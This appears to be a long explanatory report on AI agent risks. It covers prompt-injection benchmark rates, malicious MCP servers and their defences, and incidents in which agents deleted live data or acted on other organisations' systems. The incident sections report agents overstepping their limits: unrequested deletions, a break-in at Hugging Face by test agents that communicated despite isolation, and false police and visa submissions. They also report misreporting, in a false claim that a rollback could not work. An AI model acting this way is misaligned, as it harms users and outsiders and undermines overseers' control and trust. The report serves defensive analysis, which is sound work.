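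Different tests can even rank the same models differently, so a buyer who relies on one test could easily choose the wrong model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of agents reading hostile content, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. In the Gray Swan test that Anthropic used for Opus 5, Luna was the more vulnerable of the two, at 43.9% against Sol's 20.0% over fifteen attempts.

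Academic benchmarks also show that newer models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, or 15.4% when a simpler automatic check was used. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. They also made agents less likely to complete the user's task.

*LivePI* (2026) compared the places where an agent can encounter hostile text. Attacks by email succeeded 2.0% to 20.0% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks in group chats worked on every model. The researchers attribute the group chat results at least partly to how the agent software handles chat messages, so a better model alone might not fix the problem.

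### What repeated attempts add

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so pass@k suits attacks better than it suits refunds. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

```text
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested models with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, again from a Gray Swan competition. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt:

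| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Fifteen, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts because attacks work often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Agents' ordinary failures are also concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who can find out which scenarios are vulnerable can still succeed often by targeting them.

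OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra. This isn't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks, on which Sol's rate was 27.0% instead of 20.0%. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without them.

Those tests replay fixed attacks. Anthropic also used attackers that refine their text in response to what the model does. These are its results for models with extended thinking, with the number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once in brackets:

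| Agent | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Only about one in 180 attacks on the Opus 5 coding agent worked, but in a third of the scenarios at least one attack succeeded.

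The improvement since Opus 4.8 is large but may be overstated for coding, because Anthropic tested the new models with Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that had been trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself would probably do better. Shade also makes it harder to compare different companies' models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions, warns that the program was trained against Claude models and may therefore attack other models less effectively.

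The absence of successful attacks in the browser scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agent is immune. If attackers could break 2% of all browser scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of those about 7% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to the safeguards.

Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, according to VentureBeat. But when the agent operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken 78.6% of scenarios by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Opus 5, the corresponding share was 7%, or one scenario in 14. If the tests are comparable, that is a large improvement within a few months.

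### When the tool is the problem

A connected tool can also put an agent at risk. The tool's description goes into the model's context, so a dishonest developer can use the description for prompt injection.

A tool's description can also be false. Suppose a stranger publishes a version of `get_customer` that returns the right record but also sends the stranger a copy. The model receives the tool's name, description, schema and result, which all look normal, but not its code. A server installed as a package is more dangerous because it runs on the user's computer and may be able to read files unrelated to its purpose. A later update can make a harmless package malicious.

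*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers built malicious servers for twelve categories of attack and tried them in real applications. The servers were cheap to make and hard to detect. But they were demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how many malicious servers are in the public catalogues.

Honest developers can also write unsafe tools by mistake. If `get_customer` pastes the email address it receives straight into an SQL command, it is vulnerable to SQL injection. An attacker who can influence the agent's arguments through a hostile message could then run database commands that the tool was never meant to allow.

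### Scans of MCP servers

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries in the public CVE list of software flaws and confirmed 24 as flaws in MCP software. Most were of high or critical severity, and many let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. The list covers only flaws that somebody found and reported, and people are more likely to report serious ones, so it can't show how common or how serious flaws are in general.

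For *Exposed by Design* (2026), a researcher searched for MCP servers reachable over the internet, confirmed 640 and ran the full set of tests on 414. The work led to 68 security advisories, which the researcher checked by hand. Another estimate puts the number of such servers above 21,000, so the tests covered perhaps 2% of them. The sample probably also leans towards less protected servers, because it left out those that refused every test request. Over 40% of servers changed within three days, and the scan excluded servers on people's own machines.

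Tang and colleagues looked for flaws in code rather than in running servers. They applied 755 automated rules to the main function of each of 66,912 tools, and 1,044 tools (1.6%) triggered at least one alert. Nearly nine in ten alerts concerned input that the tool didn't check properly. They treat the alerts as potential flaws and don't report what share are false.

They also conclude that, among tools that do the same job, alerts are often concentrated in only some. They base this on a closer analysis of ten groups, containing 79 tools in total, which they selected to include every type of alert. In each group, between 11% and 40% of the tools had alerts. This is weak evidence of clustering, because when so few tools have alerts overall, most groups with one flagged tool will also contain unflagged ones by chance. Even so, a developer who finds an alert in one tool can often switch to another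 without one. The replacement may still be unsafe, since the rules don't cover every kind of flaw and don't check the other functions that the tool calls.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports one of the few scans with measured error rates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 130 servers without known flaws of the relevant type, and it missed ten (7.7%) of the 130 servers with such flaws. Some of the missed flaws were of types it doesn't yet look for, such as SQL injection. Scanners that read only a tool's description miss many flaws because the flaws are in the code.

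Half of the servers in that test were faulty, but the share in a catalogue is probably much lower. Suppose 1% of 100,000 servers are faulty and the scanner's real false-alarm rate is 2%, which a test on 130 servers could easily miss. The scanner would find about 920 of the 1,000 faulty servers and wrongly flag 1,980 others. Somebody would have to check all of these alarms, and about two thirds would be false.

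### Defences and their costs

Each defence deals with a different part of the problem, and each can get in the way of ordinary work:

| Attack | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text that a model would obey | Train the model to resist it | The model may ignore instructions that the user wants followed |
| Hostile text that gets past the training | Filter incoming text and outgoing tool calls | False alarms interrupt tasks |
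| Hostile text that gets past the filters | Keep untrusted text away from consequential tools | Some tasks become impossible |
| Malicious or faulty servers | Check the code and install only checked versions | Staff time and slower updates |

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attacks through fetched content fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks within fifteen attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a model may well do better against the kind of attacker it trained with. OpenAI says the training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but it gives no figure for this alongside the injection results.

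Results against fixed attacks are a poor guide to protection against an attacker who adapts. *AutoPI* cites a test of twelve defences against injection and similar attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but once attackers adapted, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them. *RAISED* (2026), which describes another training method, claims protection only against fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker also failed in its tests, but the researchers sensibly did not count this as success because the attacker had received no useful feedback.

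Filters vary widely in how much they help. Anthropic's first browser filters reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. In the newer coding tests, filters cut the rate against Opus 5 by two thirds but made almost no difference for Claude Mythos 5. EchoLeak got past a Microsoft filter built to detect prompt injection.

The safeguards behind the zero result for browsers check incoming text and outgoing tool calls. Anthropic points out that an attack must defeat both checks. This is a real advantage, but the checks may not fail independently, since a hostile request that closely resembles ordinary work might pass both.

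Even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt many long tasks. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless tool results, a task with 60 tool calls has a 45% chance of at least one interruption. Anthropic's injection results don't include the share of legitimate tasks that its filters stop, so readers can't weigh the protection against the disruption.

Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. One option is to have a model without tools read the stranger's email and return only a few fixed fields, such as a category and a date. A second model, which has the tools, never sees the email. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, uses a related approach called information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent can do with it. Ordinary program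 rules enforce the restriction, so persuasive wording can't override it, but the rules must cover every route by which data can leave.

Such designs can make an agent less useful. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. It is unclear how many tasks such designs keep agents from completing. Researchers could measure this by running the same tasks with and without the design and reporting both completed tasks and successful attacks.

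The shop can't block all text from strangers, because a customer who has moved must be able to send her new address. It could let that address through as a single field, while ordinary code takes the customer number from her verified login. A hostile message could then put a wrong address on the sender's own record, but it could not change anyone else's record or trigger a refund.

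## Reported incidents of deleted data and unauthorised actions

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking them. In April 2026 a coding agent working on another task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts, so this accident is unusually well documented. Most similar reports depend on a single post by the person who lost the data.

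### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

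On Friday 24 April the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that programs use to reach each other. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID.

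The volume held the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Crane restored the newest other copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

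### Why one request did so much damage

The agent made the initial error by running a deletion that nobody had requested on a volume in live use. There is little doubt that it did this. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and prints the same command as Crane, although their companies had opposite interests in who got the blame.

Because of the token, a mistake in a test environment led to a loss of live data. Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab disagrees and says customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. This token had the broadest scope available, covering the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

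If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong to say that narrower tokens did not exist. But the limits Abdelwahab lists concern where a token works, and Crane also complained that he couldn't limit what a token does. He needed one that could only manage web addresses. A live service's addresses presumably belong to its production environment, so a token confined to that environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

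Railway's API also carried out the request immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. This difference was also a risk for people who used the API themselves. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes using the same request to resolve a conflict between two volumes on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. The customer deleted the wrong volume, which held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent.

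The last problem was that Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. Crane quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but he had apparently not noticed it before the accident. An independent copy from Friday morning would have reduced the loss to a few hours of bookings.

The model was therefore not the only cause of the loss. A more careful model would have left the volume alone, but the token would still have been in a file where another program could find it. Even with the same model and token, a 48-hour delay would probably have saved the data, because Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. The agent's mistake still matters, though. A person doing the same job through the dashboard would have had to look for a delete button and could have reversed the deletion.

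### Whether PocketOS recovered its data

Both companies say that PocketOS got its data back. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his later message, dated 27 April, announcing that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

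No outsider seems to have checked whether the recovery was complete. But Crane had contacted lawyers a few days earlier, so he had good reason to complain if anything was still missing.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both give this figure, but they count from their direct contact, not from the deletion. Crane's statements about the delay are hard to reconcile. In his first post, he wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and had received a reply. He later said that Cooper stepped in the moment he found out. Perhaps Cooper did not realise at first how serious the loss was, but neither man explains the hours in between.

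Many readers have probably not heard that PocketOS's data was recovered, because some accounts omit or contradict this. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. *Jer Crane*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, another public collection, does mention that Railway helped to recover data. Leib reports the recovery correctly but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. A researcher who took the case from the OECD monitor would record a permanent loss, although PocketOS's customers suffered an outage and a weekend of manual work.

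Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours there too. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", but that is true at most for deleted volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had lost tables to a command run inside a live database asked for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards had covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with the `execute_sql` tool from the earlier example could delete every table without deleting the volume.

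### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the reply became the most famous part of the story. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its headline from the reply, which Crane presents as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A model answers questions about its own behaviour the same way it answers any others, by producing text that fits its context. By then the context probably contained the safety rules, a log of the commands and a question that implied the agent had done something wrong. Given the same context, a different model that had deleted nothing might well have written a similar apology. Models may have some limited access to how they arrived at an earlier output, but an explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

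The text itself contains reasons for caution. It cites a rule against destructive "git commands" (version control commands), but deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The text therefore admits to breaking a rule that did not cover what happened. It also puts all the blame on the model. Because Crane had asked about the agent, the answer focused on the agent, and his excerpt does not mention the backups, the missing confirmation or the fact that a token for web addresses could delete a database.

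The model wrote in its reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is useful as a hypothesis. Text it produced before the deletion, such as a plan that called the volume a test volume, would be better evidence. Researchers could get still better evidence by rebuilding the situation with a dummy database, running it a few hundred times, and varying one detail at a time, such as the volume's name or the wording of the rules. If the model deleted the volume far less often when its name included "production", that would support the guess as an explanation.

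An agent's report of damage is more useful than its explanation of its motives, because the owner can check the report, for example by looking at the tables in a database the agent says it has emptied. But such reports can also be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

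### Three later reports

Lemkin temporarily lost records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. As in the PocketOS case, the company whose product was involved agreed on the main facts. The evidence for the next three cases is weaker.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's July 2026 Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent used a program called Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma does this using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before use. The agent gave it the live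 database instead, so Prisma emptied that database.

The command, `prisma migrate diff`, reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because they were not in the old files Prisma used to rebuild the database. Programmers usually use "diff" to mean a comparison, so anyone going by the name would have thought the command only read data. The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped and told the developer. Most of the data was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

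In September another Reddit user reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the user had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options and to work only on copies. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test copy containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another place on the disk, in this case the user's working files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the files there.

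The user had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and nothing in the account suggests that it disobeyed deliberately. It seems to have treated the junctions as part of the copy. The agent also destroyed most of the project's version history, because that was on the same disk. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer retrieve their contents. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that commenters on Reddit blamed the user for having no backup on a remote service such as GitHub. It also notes that the post has since disappeared, which makes the story harder to check.

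The television case may not belong in this list. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats an October 2026 story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, has postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

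TV4's explanation changed. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first cited a technical fault. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor", not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a flat denial from Lindqvist, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not entirely rule out AI.

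Human error doesn't rule out deletion by an AI agent, since somebody could have carelessly given an agent access to the wrong folder. But TV4 denies that an agent deleted the data, Mastiff has declined to comment, and nobody has published a log. The failed backup is the best-supported part of the story.

| Case | Agent's access | Trigger | Loss | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token for the whole hosting account | Credential problem in a test environment | Live database and its backups | Full, according to both companies | Crane; Abdelwahab |
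| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Unclear | Records on executives and companies | Rollback worked | Lemkin's posts; Replit confirmed the deletion |
| Supabase, July 2026 | Live database | Comparison of database structures | All 22 tables | Most of the data | Antipov, from one Reddit post |
| Stock-options software, September 2026 | Files on the user's computer | Cleanup of a test copy | 48,218 files and the version history | None reported | TechRadar, from one Reddit post |
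| Television edit, October 2026 | Production server, according to anonymous sources | Unknown | Edited season | Raw footage survived, edit did not | Tom's Hardware, from Aftonbladet; TV4 blames human error |

In the PocketOS, Supabase and stock-options cases, the agent appears to have treated something live as disposable. Each command worked as designed but acted on the wrong target. The support agent may have made a similar mistake by confusing C-1024 with C-1042.

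### Agents that acted on other organisations' systems

The agents in the deletion cases had been given access or had found it on their user's computer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents they were testing or training had acted on the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. An independent investigation published in August by METR, the testing organisation, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.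 METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

METR's conclusion about motives deserves more weight than the PocketOS confession because METR investigated the agents' reasoning and collaboration during the attack, not just an answer to a question asked afterwards. But METR still inferred those motives from text that models wrote.

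In August, OpenAI moved to contain the agents by announcing a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI has also disclosed another breach of Australian government data by one of its agents.

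Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By early September it had disclosed a fourth incident.

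An agent can also cause trouble for outsiders without breaking into any system. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while working through test tasks, according to Observator News. The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete and false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Forms like these are open to anyone, so an agent with an ordinary browser tool could fill them in. The press accounts don't establish whether the police spent time on the false tip. Anthropic's explanation is that models may resort to unintended strategies when given impossible tasks.

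The incidents in tests are better evidence than a Reddit post in one respect, because the developers have complete logs and METR investigated the largest case. But the developers decide what to disclose. The Hugging Face attack first became public because the victim reported it. An outsider could not easily have traced a false visa application to an AI company's test.

### Why the cases don't give an accident rate

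A handful of deleted databases could mean that agents are dangerous or that they are remarkably safe, depending on how often people run them. Nobody has published the number of agent runs with access to live data, so there is nothing to divide the accidents by. The number of cases that become public also depends on reporting:

```text
reported cases = agent runs × accidents per run × share of accidents reported
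```

An invented example with two products shows how badly a count of news stories can mislead:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 50 million | 1 million |
| Accidents | 50 | 10 |
| Share reported | 20% | 20% |
| Reported cases | 10 | 2 |
| Accident rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Product A is in the news five times as often, although it is ten times safer per run. In the real cases, Claude was the model in the PocketOS, Supabase and stock-options accidents, but it is also very popular with programmers, as Stein's data on MCP servers built with AI help suggest. The three accidents are therefore no evidence that Claude deletes data more often than its competitors.

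The accident rate also depends on the denominator. A rate per tool call would look tiny because the total would include harmless lookups, as it does in Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. The rate among runs in which the agent had permission to delete live data would be more useful to a company like PocketOS, but it is harder to obtain because outsiders can't see each agent's permissions.

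A company that has never had an accidental deletion can't conclude much from that unless it uses agents a great deal. If it has had none in 10,000 comparable runs, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a company with 1,000 runs a day would still expect an accidental deletion every three or four days. A company with 100 runs a day would need more than three months to collect 10,000 runs.

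Journalists and readers also prefer striking cases. On 13 April a Railway customer deleted a production volume with the same request that the PocketOS agent later used, which led to a thread on a support forum. Crane's post, which described an AI agent, a nine-second deletion and a written confession, had more than 6.8 million views within days. Less striking accidents are probably much less likely to become known, as are those that companies would rather not tell their customers about.

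Quiet errors are even less likely to be reported. Someone will notice an empty database within minutes, but may never notice that an agent put a wrong address on one customer record in 5,000. Deletions therefore probably make up a smaller share of agents' mistakes than the reports suggest. The total number of incidents may also be far higher than the number of named ones. Digital Trends has reported that AI companies are examining "tens of thousands" of security incidents, but that figure is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident and the total number of agent runs.

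Controlled tests can measure how often agents take unauthorised actions, because the total number of runs is known. In September, The Next Web reported on simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These results allow a comparison of the two models in that situation. However, the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the released product makes such attacks.

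A comparison with people is also missing. Programmers deleted live databases by mistake long before they had agents, and nobody knows how often they do it per task. Hosting companies could collect some of the missing data. Railway now holds every API deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions customers reverse and compare the counts for agents and people. It would first need a reliable way to tell the two apart, since the PocketOS agent's request carried a valid token and looked the same as one from any other program.

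## What permissions, human approval and monitoring achieve

To stop its support agent from deleting customer records, a shop can write "never delete a customer record" in the agent's instructions, or it can give the agent a database account without permission to delete. The instruction makes a deletion less likely, but it is only part of the text from which the model produces its output. The model may still misjudge the situation, lose track of the rule during a long task or follow instructions in a hostile message. If the account lacks permission, the database checks this at every command and rejects the deletion whatever the model has written.

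Instructions are still necessary because permissions can't express everything. For example, the database can't check whether the customer asked for the change. But the shop should enforce limits outside the model wherever it can. Zhu and Cai propose, as a rule of thumb, widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that the surrounding system can limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them. The agent also mustn't be able to remove the limits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends running critical safeguards, such as a stop switch, on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

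### Limits outside the model

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. In the shop's database, an engineer could create one account for lookups and another for address changes:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO agent_reader;

GRANT SELECT ON customers TO agent_writer;
GRANT UPDATE (address) ON customers TO agent_writer;
```

The tool `get_customer` would use the first account, which can't change anything. `update_customer_address` would use the second, which can overwrite an address but can't delete a customer or change an email address. Both passwords should stay on the MCP server, where the agent can't access them. In the PocketOS accident, the agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task.

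The permission limits which column can be changed but not how many rows, so the tool still has to check that exactly one row has changed. Permissions can also be limited to certain hours. If the shop processes address changes between one and three in the morning, the account with write access can be locked for the rest of the day. These limits take work to set up, and an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate task, which makes it tempting to give it access to everything.

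An isolated test environment lets an agent make mistakes without affecting the live system. Anthropic argues that the isolation must cover both files and the network. Otherwise, the agent can send sensitive data out over the network or alter files that help enforce the isolation.

A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. Before an update, the shop's tool could count the rows that match the update's condition and stop if there are 8,412 instead of 1. The count has to come from the database, because the model's prediction of the command's effect may contain the same mistake as the command. This check doesn't catch an update that changes the right number of rows but the wrong ones, such as a new address saved to another customer's record. Developers should also first test a supposedly harmless preview command on a disposable copy, since the Supabase user lost 22 tables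 to a command named "diff".

With delayed deletion, the system hides a record at once but erases it only after, say, 30 days. This protects the data only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent's account can't erase the hidden records early. Delayed deletion doesn't protect overwritten data, so the shop would also need a history of old addresses. That history would make the agent's most likely mistake, a wrong address, easy to correct.

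Backups are the last resort. They should be in a different account, with credentials that the agent never receives, and someone should regularly test whether they can be restored.

### MCP's labels for read-only and destructive tools

The annotations that MCP allows on a tool include four labels, which let an application treat a lookup differently from a deletion. The specification calls them hints and defines what an application should assume if a label is missing:

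| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may overwrite or delete, not just add | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside systems, such as the web | Yes |

By default, an application should treat an unlabelled tool as able to destroy data. An honest developer would label `get_customer` as read-only. `update_customer_address` is destructive, because the old address disappears, but also idempotent, because setting the same address twice does no extra harm.

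A tool's read-only label is only as trustworthy as the server that supplies it. If an application skips the approval prompt for every tool with this label, a dishonest developer has a reason to apply it to a tool that writes data. An honest developer may also forget to change the label when a new version of the tool starts writing data.

Applications can therefore safely use an untrusted server's labels to add caution but not to remove it. If a server labels a tool destructive, the application loses little by accepting the label and asking the user for approval. It should accept a "read-only" label only if it trusts the server or something else enforces the restriction.

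The labels also apply to a whole tool, not to individual calls. `execute_sql` needs the destructive label because it can delete a table, so an application that follows the labels would ask for approval even before harmless lookups. The shop could avoid this by adding a second SQL tool that uses the read-only account. The database would then enforce that tool's read-only label.

### Controls in 1,723 MCP applications

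The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require applications to ask for approval. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined how developers handle this choice. They collected 1,723 applications from GitHub that connect to MCP servers and have at least ten stars. They developed categories by hand from 50 of them, then used a language model to classify the rest from their code. In a check of 30 random applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

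| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| A log of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A list for switching servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| An approval step that blocks the call until the user answers | 37.2% |
| All three | 32.3% |
| Neither a list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

One application in the study, ChatMCP, shows a dialog before each tool call and waits for the user to allow or cancel it. Another, NextChat, records the request in a log and runs it. In 62.8% of the applications, as in NextChat, the model's request is enough to run any tool that is switched on.

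This doesn't mean that 62.8% of applications are unsafe. Majeed and colleagues didn't examine what the connected servers are allowed to do, only the applications themselves, and an assistant that can only look up the weather hardly needs an approval step. Almost a third of the applications are infrastructure or developer tools rather than assistants for end users. The study also counts each application equally, however many people use it.

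Some of the 37.2% of applications with an approval step may offer less protection than they appear to. 5ire, for example, asks the first time a tool runs, but if the user chooses "always", it doesn't ask about that tool again.

Logs are the most common control, but they don't stop an agent from doing anything. They are useful if, for example, they let an employee find every address the agent changed last night and restore the old ones. Majeed and colleagues counted an application as having logs even if it recorded only connections or errors, so many of the logs in their study may not be good enough for this. A log that the agent can edit is also poor evidence after an accident.

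### How people answer permission requests

An approval step helps only if the person reads the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited more broadly. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

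People do distinguish between requests. About three quarters check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and most have firm views on what they would allow:

| Request | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
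| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion of any kind | Would never grant | 23.4% |

These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and they are not entirely consistent. In a separate question, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 claimed close attention without saying that they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues didn't observe anyone at work or use records from the tools, and the volunteers probably pay less attention than they reported.

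Interview participants described why their attention fades. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast assistant. Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third described having a deadline in three hours and no time to read anything the agent produced.

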